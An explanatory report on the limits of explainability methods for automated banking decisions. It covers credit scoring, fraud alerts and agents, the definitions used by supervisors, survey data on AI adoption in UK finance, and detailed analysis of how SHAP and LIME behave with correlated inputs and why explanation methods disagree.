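# Limits of conventional explainability methods for automated decisions in banking

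## What a bank has to explain, and to whom

Banks make many decisions about their customers with statistical models. A model takes data about a person or a transaction and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will not repay. The bank acts on that number, sometimes with no employee involved. Older credit models were short formulas that an analyst could read line by line. Many newer ones come from machine learning, in which software derives the relation between inputs and output from past cases. These models can have thousands of interacting parameters, and nobody can read them as they would a formula. Some banks now also use agents, which are systems that pursue a task over several steps and act through other software. An agent is usually built on a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and generates text.

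People inside and outside a bank want to know why a system produced a particular result. Computer scientists have developed standard methods for explaining this, and banks have older paperwork that serves the same purpose. Nearly all of these methods and documents assume a single model that turns a fixed set of inputs into one output.

### Three decisions

The first example is a refused loan. An applicant fills in a form, the bank adds her credit history, and a model turns a few dozen inputs into a score. The bank refuses the loan because the score falls below its cut-off.

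A blocked card payment is another example. A customer tries to pay for a hotel room abroad, a fraud model scores the payment before the bank authorises it, and the bank declines it. He rings the call centre from the reception desk.

The last is a fraud alert, where monitoring software flags some transfers on an account and someone has to find out whether they are fraudulent. A human investigator opens the payment history, checks the customer's records, looks up the recipient and writes a note that recommends closing the alert or passing it on. An agent can go through the same steps with software tools, then hand its note to an employee or, if the bank allows it, close the alert itself. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks* lists fraud investigation, lending paperwork and compliance reviews among the obvious jobs for agents, because employees doing this work gather information from several systems,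 apply established rules and move cases between departments.

Four kinds of people may ask for an explanation of these decisions, for different purposes. One is the validator, who checks independently of the developers that a model is sound and fit for its use. Another is the supervisor, which here means the public authority that oversees the bank.

| Who asks | Refused loan | Blocked card payment | Fraud alert investigated by an agent |
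| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | To correct an error in her file, contest the refusal, or change something and reapply | To get the payment through, and to learn whether the card is safe | To get an account unfrozen, if the bank has frozen it; otherwise the customer may never hear of the alert |
| Bank employee | To uphold or reverse the refusal after a complaint | To release the payment or keep the block, with the customer on the phone | To accept or reject the agent's recommendation |
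| Validator | To judge whether the model weighs sensible things across all applicants | To judge whether the model catches fraud without blocking too many honest customers | To judge whether the investigations are sound as a rule, including those nobody reread |
| Supervisor | To check that the bank lends lawfully and prudently | To check that the bank controls fraud and treats customers fairly | To establish what happened and who answers for it |

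No single explanation suits all twelve cells. The call-centre employee needs one they can use within a minute or two, whereas a validator can spend weeks on the same model and would find the employee's version useless. The audiences' needs sometimes conflict, since telling every customer exactly which pattern triggered a block also tells fraudsters.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a review of regulatory guidance, finds that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences such as senior management, consumers and regulators. It was written for the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. The paper cites some exceptions. The international association of insurance supervisors wants the depth of an explanation to suit the recipient, with more technical detail for auditors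 and supervisors than for policyholders. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, examined explainability more closely where a firm had to justify decisions to people such as clients, employees or auditors. It asked what drove an application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions.

### What counts as an explanation

Explainability and interpretability have no settled definitions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a person can be told why a model produced a given output, such as a recommendation to accept an application. They define interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at the output. An interpretable model is therefore also explainable. But a model can be explainable without being interpretable, because one can describe its behaviour and give reasons for an output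 without being able to follow the computation. Both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor asked whether a model is explainable will often have to answer that it is to a certain extent.

In 2023 the US standards body NIST assigned the two questions the other way round, using explainability for how a system made a decision, and interpretability for why it did so and what the decision means to the user. US bank regulators are closer to NIST, defining explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, describes it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which is nearer to interpretability in the Basel definitions. A bank that promises an "explainable" model might therefore mean that it can give reasons for each refusal, or that its staff can follow how the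 model works. The Basel definitions are more useful for banking because they separate these two promises, and a bank may well be able to keep only one of them.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation identifies the inputs that drove one output, while a global explanation describes patterns that hold across all of a model's outputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate global explanations with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with individual customers. An accurate global explanation can be no help with a single case. For example, income may matter most in a credit model across all applicants, while one applicant was refused because she missed a payment three years ago.

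An explanation is also different from a justification. An explanation of the refused loan identifies what produced the refusal, while a justification gives good grounds for refusing. Suppose the applicant's score depended mostly on her postal code. An explanation that reports this is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what produced the output, and it is also the best evidence she could have that the bank treated her badly. Suppose instead that a loan officer later reads her file, notices that her debts are high, and records that as the reason, although the model gave the debts almost no weight. The refusal may be defensible, but the recorded reason is false, and a validator who relied on it would learn nothing about how the model will score the next applicant. Even careful writers confuse explanation with justification. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, for example, say that explaining a complex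 model requires "reasoning and justification for why the model made certain decisions".

The same distinction matters for the fraud alert. An agent can write a well-argued note in favour of closing it, but the employee who has to sign needs to know both whether the arguments are good and whether the agent did the checks the note mentions.

### The conventional tools

Some models need no separate method of explanation. A decision tree, for instance, is a series of if-then questions, and anyone can trace an application through them to its result. For models that people cannot read this way, analysts use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model is built.

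The best-known method is SHAP, which scores each input's share in the output by averaging that input's contribution over all combinations of the other inputs. Methods that score inputs in this way are called feature attribution methods. For the refused loan, SHAP might attribute most of the shortfall in the applicant's score to her credit history and a smaller part to her income. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, UK financial firms reported in 2024 that they used SHAP and measures of feature importance more than any other explanation methods.

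LIME works on one case at a time. It makes slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model, and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simpler model's weights indicate which inputs mattered for cases similar to that one.

A counterfactual explanation states a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that she would have received the loan if her income had been £45,000. A layperson can understand this explanation without knowing anything about the model.

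Reason codes and model documentation are two further tools, both administrative. Reason codes are short standard statements of the main reasons for refusing credit, like those in a refusal letter. Model documentation is a written account of a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations, which the bank's validators, and later its supervisors, can examine.

All of these fit the refused loan well. The blocked payment has the same form, but with far more cases and much less time for each. The agent's investigation is different because it has no fixed list of inputs to score. What the agent looks up at each step depends on what it found at the step before.

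### How far banks have automated decisions

Industry surveys count firms and systems, so they don show how many customers automated decisions reach. A single fraud model, for example, may score every card payment a bank handles. The surveys do give a fair idea, based on firms' own accounts, of how much authority firms have handed to automated systems.

The most informative survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026. It is the fourth on the subject that the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them use AI. Only the 105 firms that completed the full survey received the questions about agents. Of those, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14%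 planned to within a year.

What the agents may do is more telling than how many firms have them:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of full-survey respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

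Firms could evidently report more than one kind. Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. The most common agents were for office productivity and writing code, and 16% of respondents used agents to automate communication with customers. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. For the fraud alert, an agent is more likely at present to investigate and recommend, leaving the decision to an employee, who needs an explanation good enough to provide grounds for disagreeing with the recommendation.

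Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since the previous survey, and that these figures describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. The participants include insurers and investment firms as well as banks. Large firms strongly affect any count of systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that the firms rated highly material.

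The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 respondents. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that 55% of the AI use cases in it involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. That 2% and the 2% from 2026 cannot show whether autonomy has changed, because the earlier figure is a share of use cases for AI of every kind and the later one is a share of firms with a particular kind of agent. Low autonomy among agents also does not mean that people make the decisions. The table above leaves out scoring models that refuse loans or block cards by themselves, because they are not agents.

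Banks expect to automate many more decisions, according to a survey that FT Longitude, a research business owned by the Financial Times, ran with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports the results from 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. Seventy-six per cent of the banks expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, and 41% say they already use AI agents. Sixty-three per cent of the leaders would accept a black-box model, one whose decision-making they could see little or nothing of, if it performed better than an explainable one. The study presents these numbers as evidence of a gap in governance, but the sponsors have a commercial interest in that conclusion because closing such gaps is part of their business. The 76% is best read as a record of what executives told a vendor-sponsored survey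 they expected five years ahead. The 63% comes from a hypothetical question, but it is disquieting because it suggests that many banks would give up explainability for better performance if their supervisors let them.

The trade press is more sceptical. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, written for the industry publication Risk.net, advise readers to take claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", because there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the returns. The published figures vary widely, which supports their point about the definition. Agents are in use at 80% of the UK firms and 41% of the banks in the vendors' survey, while Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* cites a global survey in which about 21% of financial firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage, most of them probably young technology companies. Different samples explain some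 of this variation, but probably not all of it. Evident's *Why agentic is so hard* adds that even banks that have launched agentic tools, such as BNY and Capital One, keep people involved at every step. One executive told Evident that the difficulty was understanding why agents act as they do, and that it was harder to find where they go wrong in more complex tasks.

*The Mills Review*, from the FCA, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, but acknowledges that nobody knows how far this will go. Supervisors are behind the firms they question in adopting AI. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 40% of firms reported an advanced stage of AI adoption, compared with 20% of regulators.

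How well banks say they understand the systems they already run depends on who built them. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms in the 2026 survey relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did for systems bought from outside. Bought-in systems made up 53% of those that firms rated highly material. An employee asked to explain a blocked payment may therefore be passing on what a supplier has told the bank. Some firms also doubt that a full understanding is still a realistic aim. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that, at meetings the central bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants argued that validation could not continue in its present form as generative AI and agents spread. They thought the traditional emphasis on how inputs map to outputs was no longer tenable for increasingly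 complex models, and wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits around what whole systems do.

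## What feature attributions measure when inputs are correlated

SHAP and LIME are meant to describe how a model's inputs map to its output, which can be difficult even for a one-line model with two inputs. When inputs are correlated, meaning they tend to rise and fall together, there is more than one defensible way to divide the output between them. Many inputs to credit models are correlated. For example, bigger loans have bigger repayments, and people who earn more usually have more in savings.

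### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose usefulness depends on who else is playing. Researchers later applied his rule to predictions, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the best-known version the name SHAP. The inputs take the place of the players. The winnings are the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output over all applicants. The share of input *i* is

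$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *S* is any set of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. The number of inputs in *S* is |*S*|. *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output given only the applicant's values for the inputs in *S*. The square bracket is therefore the change in the expected output when one also learns the value of *i*.

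If the applicant's inputs are revealed one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With three inputs, say income, debts and credit history, income has a one-third chance of coming first, a one-third chance of coming last, and a one-sixth chance each of coming second after debts or second after credit history. The formula weights each change by its probability and adds up the results, so an input's share is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

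The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. If the average is 600 and an applicant scores 540, her attributions sum to −60. Two inputs that make the same change when added to any set of other inputs get equal shares, an input that never changes anything gets zero, and an input's share for the sum of two models is the sum of its shares for each model. Shapley's rule is the only one with all of these properties. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If the inputs are independent of one another, an input's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

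### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME a year before SHAP. It looks for a simple model that minimises the sum of two penalties, one for departing from the complex model's outputs near the case in question and one for being complicated. Their examples were mostly texts and images. For tables of numbers, such as loan applications, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the software does by default:

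1. It splits the range of each input into four bins, so that each bin holds a quarter of the training data.
2. It makes 5,000 artificial applications. For each input it picks a bin at random and then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin.
3. It runs the artificial applications through the complex model and records the scores.
4. It notes which inputs of each artificial application fall in the same bin as the real applicant's, and gives more weight to applications with more matches.
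5. It fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the scores from the matches, and reports the largest coefficients.

The result might be that an income between £18,000 and £26,000 lowered the applicant's score. The weights in step 4 apply to the artificial applications and depend only on how closely their inputs match the real ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, in their review for supervisors, incorrectly describe this step as giving higher weights to risk factors that leave the output similar.

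These weights make LIME (the L stands for "local") less local than its name suggests. With the default setting that Garreau and von Luxburg give, an artificial application that matches the real one on no input still has about half the weight of one that matches on every input. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) also warns that the default sample looks more like a global neighbourhood than a local one. The fit can be poor if the complex model bends sharply near the case, although Ribeiro and colleagues note that an analyst can measure the fit and report it with the explanation.

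LIME and SHAP also explain slightly different things. SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average over everyone, as Aas, Jullum and Løland point out in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), whereas LIME explains how it differs from the average over similar cases. The two methods are still closely related. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression like LIME's produces Shapley values with the right weights, and their Kernel SHAP software uses such a regression.

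Step 2 is the important step for correlated inputs because the software draws each input separately. Correlations in the training data therefore leave "no trace" in the artificial applications, as Garreau and von Luxburg put it. Some of these applications will combine an enormous loan with a tiny monthly repayment.

### What to do about absent inputs

A credit model cannot run with half its inputs missing. To work out *v*(*S*), an analyst has to fill in the absent inputs with plausible values, run the model, and average over many such fillings. There are two main ways to do this:

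- Interventional SHAP draws the absent inputs from the data without regard to the known ones: $v(S) = \mathrm{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$.
- Conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that share the known values: $v(S) = \mathrm{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

Here *f* is the model, $x_S$ the applicant's known values, $X_{\bar S}$ the absent inputs, and E an average. If the known and absent inputs are independent, the two averages are equal.

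Suppose that loan size and monthly repayment can each be high (1) or low (0), with equal chance, and that they always agree. The model's score is 100 times loan size, so repayment does not enter into it. The average score is 50. An applicant with both inputs high scores 100, which leaves 50 points to attribute. The expected score depends on what one knows about her:

| Known inputs | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
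| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Loan size only | 100 | 100 |
| Monthly repayment only | 50 | 100 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

The columns differ in one cell, the expected score when only her high repayment is known. Interventional SHAP draws the loan size at random, which gives an expected score of 50. Conditional SHAP draws it from applicants with high repayments, who all have large loans, so the expected score is 100.

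SHAP then averages each input's contribution over the two possible orders. Under interventional SHAP, loan size adds 50 points whether it comes first or second, and repayment never adds any, so their attributions are 50 and 0. Under conditional SHAP, whichever input comes first adds 50 points, because the other can be inferred from it, and the second adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets an attribution of 25.

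Another model could calculate the score as 100 times the monthly repayment, without using loan size. Every real applicant would get the same score as before. Interventional SHAP would give 0 to loan size and 50 to repayment, while conditional SHAP would again give 25 to each. Two banks using the same software could therefore refuse the same people on the same scores but give them opposite explanations.

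Interventional attributions can stray much further than this. If the score is 1,100 times loan size minus 1,000 times repayment, every real applicant still gets 0 or 100, but interventional SHAP attributes 550 points to loan size and −500 to repayment. These numbers describe the formula correctly. They reflect how it would score someone with a large loan and a small repayment, but the data contain no such person. A validator could check the model against every past applicant without learning whether it would score such a person sensibly.

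Shapley's uniqueness proof does not help with the choice of *v*, because it applies only once *v* is fixed. Conditional SHAP gives 25 points to the repayment, which the model does not use, without breaking the rule that an input which never changes anything gets zero. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains that this rule is about changes to *v*. Learning the repayment does change *v*, because it changes the expected score.

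Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 inputs summarising a year of daily balances and transactions in customers' accounts. They then compared Kernel SHAP, which treats inputs as independent, with a conditional version. The two methods gave similar attributions for inputs that were nearly independent of the rest, such as the variability of a savings balance relative to its mean. They gave very different attributions for the maximum balance on the checking account, which was correlated with many other inputs.

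A bank may not know which version it is using. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, but to make it easier to compute, they assumed that inputs are independent, which gives the interventional average. Kernel SHAP therefore computes a different quantity from the one they defined. Customers are even less likely to know which version was used. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce an example explanation from insurance supervisors, based on SHAP, which tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. If people in some areas have more accidents, driving history and location are correlated, and the percentages depend on which average was used, which the customer isn't told.

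### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues think interventional SHAP is right. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Only the numbers cause the output, and an analyst can change the number for loan size without changing the one for repayment, even though the two may be inseparable in reality. They would therefore measure an input's effect by setting it and leaving the others as they normally are. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was better than their definition, and researchers who replaced the approximation with a more accurate conditional average were making SHAP worse.

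Aas and colleagues, who were among those researchers, hold that attributions which assume independence can be very wrong when inputs are correlated, even for a linear model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, describes their view as the opposite position for risk management. In that view, interventional SHAP evaluates the model at combinations of inputs that never occur, so it produces implausibly large attributions for highly correlated inputs, like the 550 and −500 above.

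Both groups ran experiments that favored their own approach, but they measured error against different true values. Janzing and colleagues fitted linear models to correlated data, including measurements from smartphones, and found that interventional SHAP had smaller errors. They took the true attribution to be the weight times the input's distance from its average, which is what interventional SHAP computes for a linear model. Aas and colleagues took it to be the exact conditional Shapley value, and simulated data with varying degrees of correlation. In their simplest simulation, every conditional estimate beat Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In one with ten inputs, made to resemble the mortgage data, the best estimate cut the average error from 1.182 to 0.199. These experiments test how well the software estimates each quantity, so they don't help a bank decide which quantity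 to use.

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. A refused applicant wants to know about the bank's particular model, so her explanation should be true to the model, which calls for interventional SHAP. A biologist who uses a model to find out which genes affect a disease wants attributions that are true to the data, for which conditional SHAP is better.

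They tested the lending case on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. After training a model to predict default, they ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. But that ranking was almost bound to do better, because their model was a logistic regression. Such a model is linear on the scale they used, so the interventional attribution is exactly the change from replacing an input with its average. The test also changes one input and holds the rest fixed, as Janzing and colleagues would, but an applicant who asks for a smaller loan will usually have a smaller repayment too.

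The biological case used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The model was a Lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it spread credit to genes correlated with the ones the Lasso had picked.

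I would not separate the two purposes too sharply, since a bank has both. A validator needs attributions that are true to the model to understand how it will treat the next applicant. The validator also has to judge whether the model has learned a real pattern in defaults, which is a question about the data.

### The Bank of England staff experiment

*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, reports an experiment on how badly correlation affects the common methods. The post gives the views of Cickovic and Serafino, two members of the Bank's Model Review and Development Division, and not those of the Bank. They generated two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in one data set and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, which the post describes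 as typical of credit and economic data. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, so each input's true importance was known from its coefficient.

Cickovic and Serafino fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each data set. Random forests and gradient boosting both combine many decision trees. They explained each model with SHAP, LIME and two global methods, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input and measures how much accuracy the model loses. For the top ten inputs, they then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each method's ranking with the order of the true coefficients. The correlation is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones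 and negative when one order tends to reverse the other. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

With independent inputs, all the methods came close to 1 and varied little between runs. With correlated inputs, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, the results varied widely, and some were negative. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and inputs with little or no true effect took its place. A bank has one data set, not 500, so it cannot tell whether its ranking is accurate. The post concludes that feature attribution is unreliable under realistic conditions and should not be the main way of understanding a model.

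The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because Cickovic and Serafino measured only the combined result of two steps, learning a model from the data and explaining that model. An error at either step lowers the agreement between the true coefficients and the final ranking.

Correlated inputs are likely to cause errors in what a model learns. The loan-size model and the repayment model fit the same data equally well, so the data don't determine which one an algorithm will learn. A random forest may well split on an input that has no true effect because it is correlated with one that does. The fitted model then uses that input, so a method that ranks it highly describes the model faithfully, even though this counts as a failure of explanation in the experiment.

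The gene data provide direct evidence that how a model learns affects its attributions. Chen and colleagues repeated their test on the same data with an Elastic Net, a regression that tends to share weight among correlated inputs, whereas a Lasso picks one. Interventional SHAP recovered more of the true genes from the Elastic Net than from the Lasso.

The linear regression in the Bank staff's experiment makes it possible to separate the two steps, because its weights are visible. For a linear model, interventional SHAP depends only on an input's weight and how far its values lie from the average, however correlated the inputs are. Partial dependence and permutation importance depend only on the weight and the spread of the values. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's weights. So all of these methods should rank the inputs of a linear regression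 correctly if the regression has found the right weights.

With 50,000 rows, linear regression has very probably estimated the weights accurately. Consider a severe case in which the other 49 inputs together account for 90% of the variation in some input. If that input has a standard deviation of 1, the textbook formula gives its weight a standard error of only about 1.4% of the standard deviation of the noise. Unless the noise was very large, the ranking score for linear regression should therefore stay close to 1 in the correlated data. Readers can check this in the post's charts, which show each model separately. If linear regression holds up and the other models do not, most of the error probably arose during learning. If linear regression also does badly, the set-up is the likely cause. The inputs might have had unequal spreads, which would make the raw coefficients the wrong standard,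 or the SHAP software might have used a conditional average.

The result still matters because many people in banks read a SHAP ranking as a list of what drives default, and the experiment shows that this is a bad idea even when the true outcome is a simple weighted sum of the inputs. But it is of very little help to a refused applicant who wants to know what the bank's model did with her application. Testing whether SHAP explains that correctly would require comparing the explanations with the fitted models, as Janzing and colleagues did for linear models.

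### Grouped, conditional and causal attribution

The simplest remedy is to report a single attribution for inputs that belong together. In the loan example, an analyst can add the two attributions and report 50 points for "loan terms". Interventional and conditional SHAP then give the same result for all three models, including the one with 550 and −500. Cickovic and Serafino favour this approach, with groups such as credit behaviour, stability or socioeconomic status. They also point out that many machine-learning projects use large sets of raw or automatically generated variables and seldom group them. They add that defining sensible groups can become a separate research task when many variables are correlated.

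Aas and colleagues used an algorithm that measured how closely each pair of their 28 mortgage inputs moved together and sorted the inputs into 12 clusters. Conditional SHAP and Kernel SHAP still disagreed, because the clusters were still correlated with one another. For one borrower, conditional SHAP ranked one cluster as the biggest factor raising the probability of default, while Kernel SHAP showed the same cluster lowering it. Grouping also hides the contribution of each input. If a group called "socioeconomic status" contains the applicant's postal code, a validator looking for discrimination needs to see the postal code by itself.

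Conditional SHAP, by contrast, can reveal the influence of a characteristic that the model does not use directly. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, without using body mass index as an input. When they added body mass index to the list of inputs to explain, conditional SHAP gave it a substantial attribution because it was correlated with inputs the model did use, such as waist circumference. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "indirect influence" debate for the question of whether such an input deserves credit.

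The answer matters in practice to lenders. Cickovic and Serafino recall the Apple Card controversy of 2019, when women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. Interventional SHAP would give gender an attribution of zero in any model that did not use it as an input, no matter how the model treated women. Conditional SHAP could give gender a nonzero attribution if the bank had data on its customers' gender. But Chen and colleagues concede that simpler checks, such as looking for inputs correlated with the sensitive characteristic, can find the same problem.

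Conditional SHAP is much less attractive as an explanation for customers. It cannot distinguish the loan-size model from the repayment model. In the health data, adding body mass index to the list also reduced the importance of the other inputs, so the attributions depended on which variables the analyst chose to display. The method is also hard to apply because it requires estimating the distribution of the absent inputs given every possible set of known ones. Aas and colleagues found that the best way to do this depended on the shape of the data. Even under simplifying assumptions, the calculation for the 1,000 genes took six hours on a laptop, while fitting an Elastic Net, which spread the credit by itself, took seconds. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) treats the two kinds of SHAP as having complementary defects: conditional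 SHAP gives credit to inputs the model does not use, and interventional SHAP evaluates the model on cases unlike any in the data.

Causal SHAP tries to avoid both defects by using knowledge of how the inputs affect each other. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) defines *v*(*S*) as the expected output after setting the inputs in *S* and letting any inputs they cause respond. In the loan example, a bank calculates the repayment from the loan size, so changing the size changes the repayment but not the other way round. For the model that uses only loan size, causal SHAP gives 50 to loan size and 0 to the repayment, like interventional SHAP. For the model that uses only the repayment, it gives 25 to each. The 25 points for loan size are its indirect effect through the repayment. Interventional SHAP shows only direct effects, so it would give loan size nothing.

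These seem to me the most sensible answers of any version, but they depend on an assumption that can't be derived from the data. Heskes and colleagues constructed four causal models of two inputs: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, something else causes both, or each affects the other. The data looked identical in all four, yet the correct attributions differed. Cickovic and Serafino consider the method impractical for routine use because few projects have a full causal diagram. That is slightly too strict, since Heskes and colleagues provide a version that needs only a partial ordering of the inputs, but even a partial ordering can be hard to justify. A lender knows that loan size determines the repayment because it calculates the repayment itself. It is much less able to say whether low savings lead people to miss payments, or whether missed payments and the resulting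 charges reduce their savings.

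## Why explanation methods disagree and can mislead

A refused applicant's explanation depends partly on how the software treats correlated inputs. She might also have received different reasons if the bank had used another explanation method or trained another equally accurate model, or if her file had been slightly different. This variation matters most when she disputes the refusal.

A good explanation is faithful to what produced the output. Usually it should also be stable, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. Neither property guarantees the other. Software that gave low income as the reason for every refusal would be stable but wrong about anyone refused for missed payments.

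Stability is fairly easy to measure by comparing explanations. Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is usually no independently known correct explanation to check against. A linear model is an exception because its weights are visible. For complicated models, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a unique true reason generally does not exist, because there are several sensible ways to summarise how thousands of parameters produce one number. The paper compares the problem to clustering data, where nobody can prove that one of two reasonable groupings is more correct.

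One way to test an explanation is to remove the inputs it ranks highest and measure how much the score changes. But the tester has to substitute other values for the removed inputs, which favours explanation methods that substitute values in the same way, as in Chen and colleagues' LendingClub experiment. Tests can still rule out bad methods, such as those whose explanations stay the same when the model changes.

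Whether an explanation looks plausible is a poor test of whether it is correct. Bordt and colleagues trained one model on breast cancer data, where it reached 96% accuracy, and another on the same data with random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart. The comparison is slightly unfair to SHAP because the researchers rescaled every explanation to the same total size, and the attributions for the model trained on random labels were probably much smaller before that. But a bank that shows only a ranking of inputs also leaves out the size of the attributions.

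### Methods that rank inputs differently

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that the scores different methods gave to inputs were not comparable. They instead compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

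The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of inputs that two explanations, *a* and *b*, have in common among their top *k*:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(a) \cap \text{top}_k(b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the inputs that hold the same position in both lists. Suppose LIME's top three for the refused loan are missed payments, debts and income, while SHAP's are missed payments, income and loan size. Feature agreement is 2/3, but rank agreement is 1/3, because only missed payments hold the same position.

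Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on two datasets. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's output changes as an input changes. The COMPAS dataset has seven inputs on 4,937 American defendants rated by a commercial tool as high or low risks for reoffending. German Credit has 20 inputs on 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations between their rankings of the inputs for multiple defendants. Sampling noise explains little of this disagreement, since the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized.

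Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, but part of that difference may come from how agreement was measured. On average, two random rankings agree on one position in seven when there are seven inputs, but on only one in 20 when there are 20. Feature agreement can also be misleadingly high. Any two top-five lists drawn from seven inputs must share at least three, and two random lists would share 71% of their entries on average.

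Which methods disagreed is more informative than how much, because the gradient methods split into two groups according to what they measure. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby points. The other two methods multiply gradients, one by the input's value and the other by the input's distance from a baseline. They agreed closely with each other but disagreed strongly with the first two.

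Explanation methods can disagree even when none of them is in error, as a linear model shows. Suppose a credit score rises by 30 points for each standard deviation of income and falls by 20 points for each standard deviation of debt. An applicant's income is 0.1 standard deviations below average, and her debt is 2 standard deviations above average.

| Input | Gradient | Interventional SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
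| Income | +30 | −3 |
| Debts | −20 | −40 |

The two methods rank the inputs in opposite orders and give income opposite signs, so their rank agreement is zero. Both are exactly right, because her score is most sensitive to income but her debts account for most of the gap between her score and the average applicant's. A bank's request for "the most important inputs" could mean either sensitivity or contribution to that gap, so disagreement doesn't prove that either method is unfaithful.

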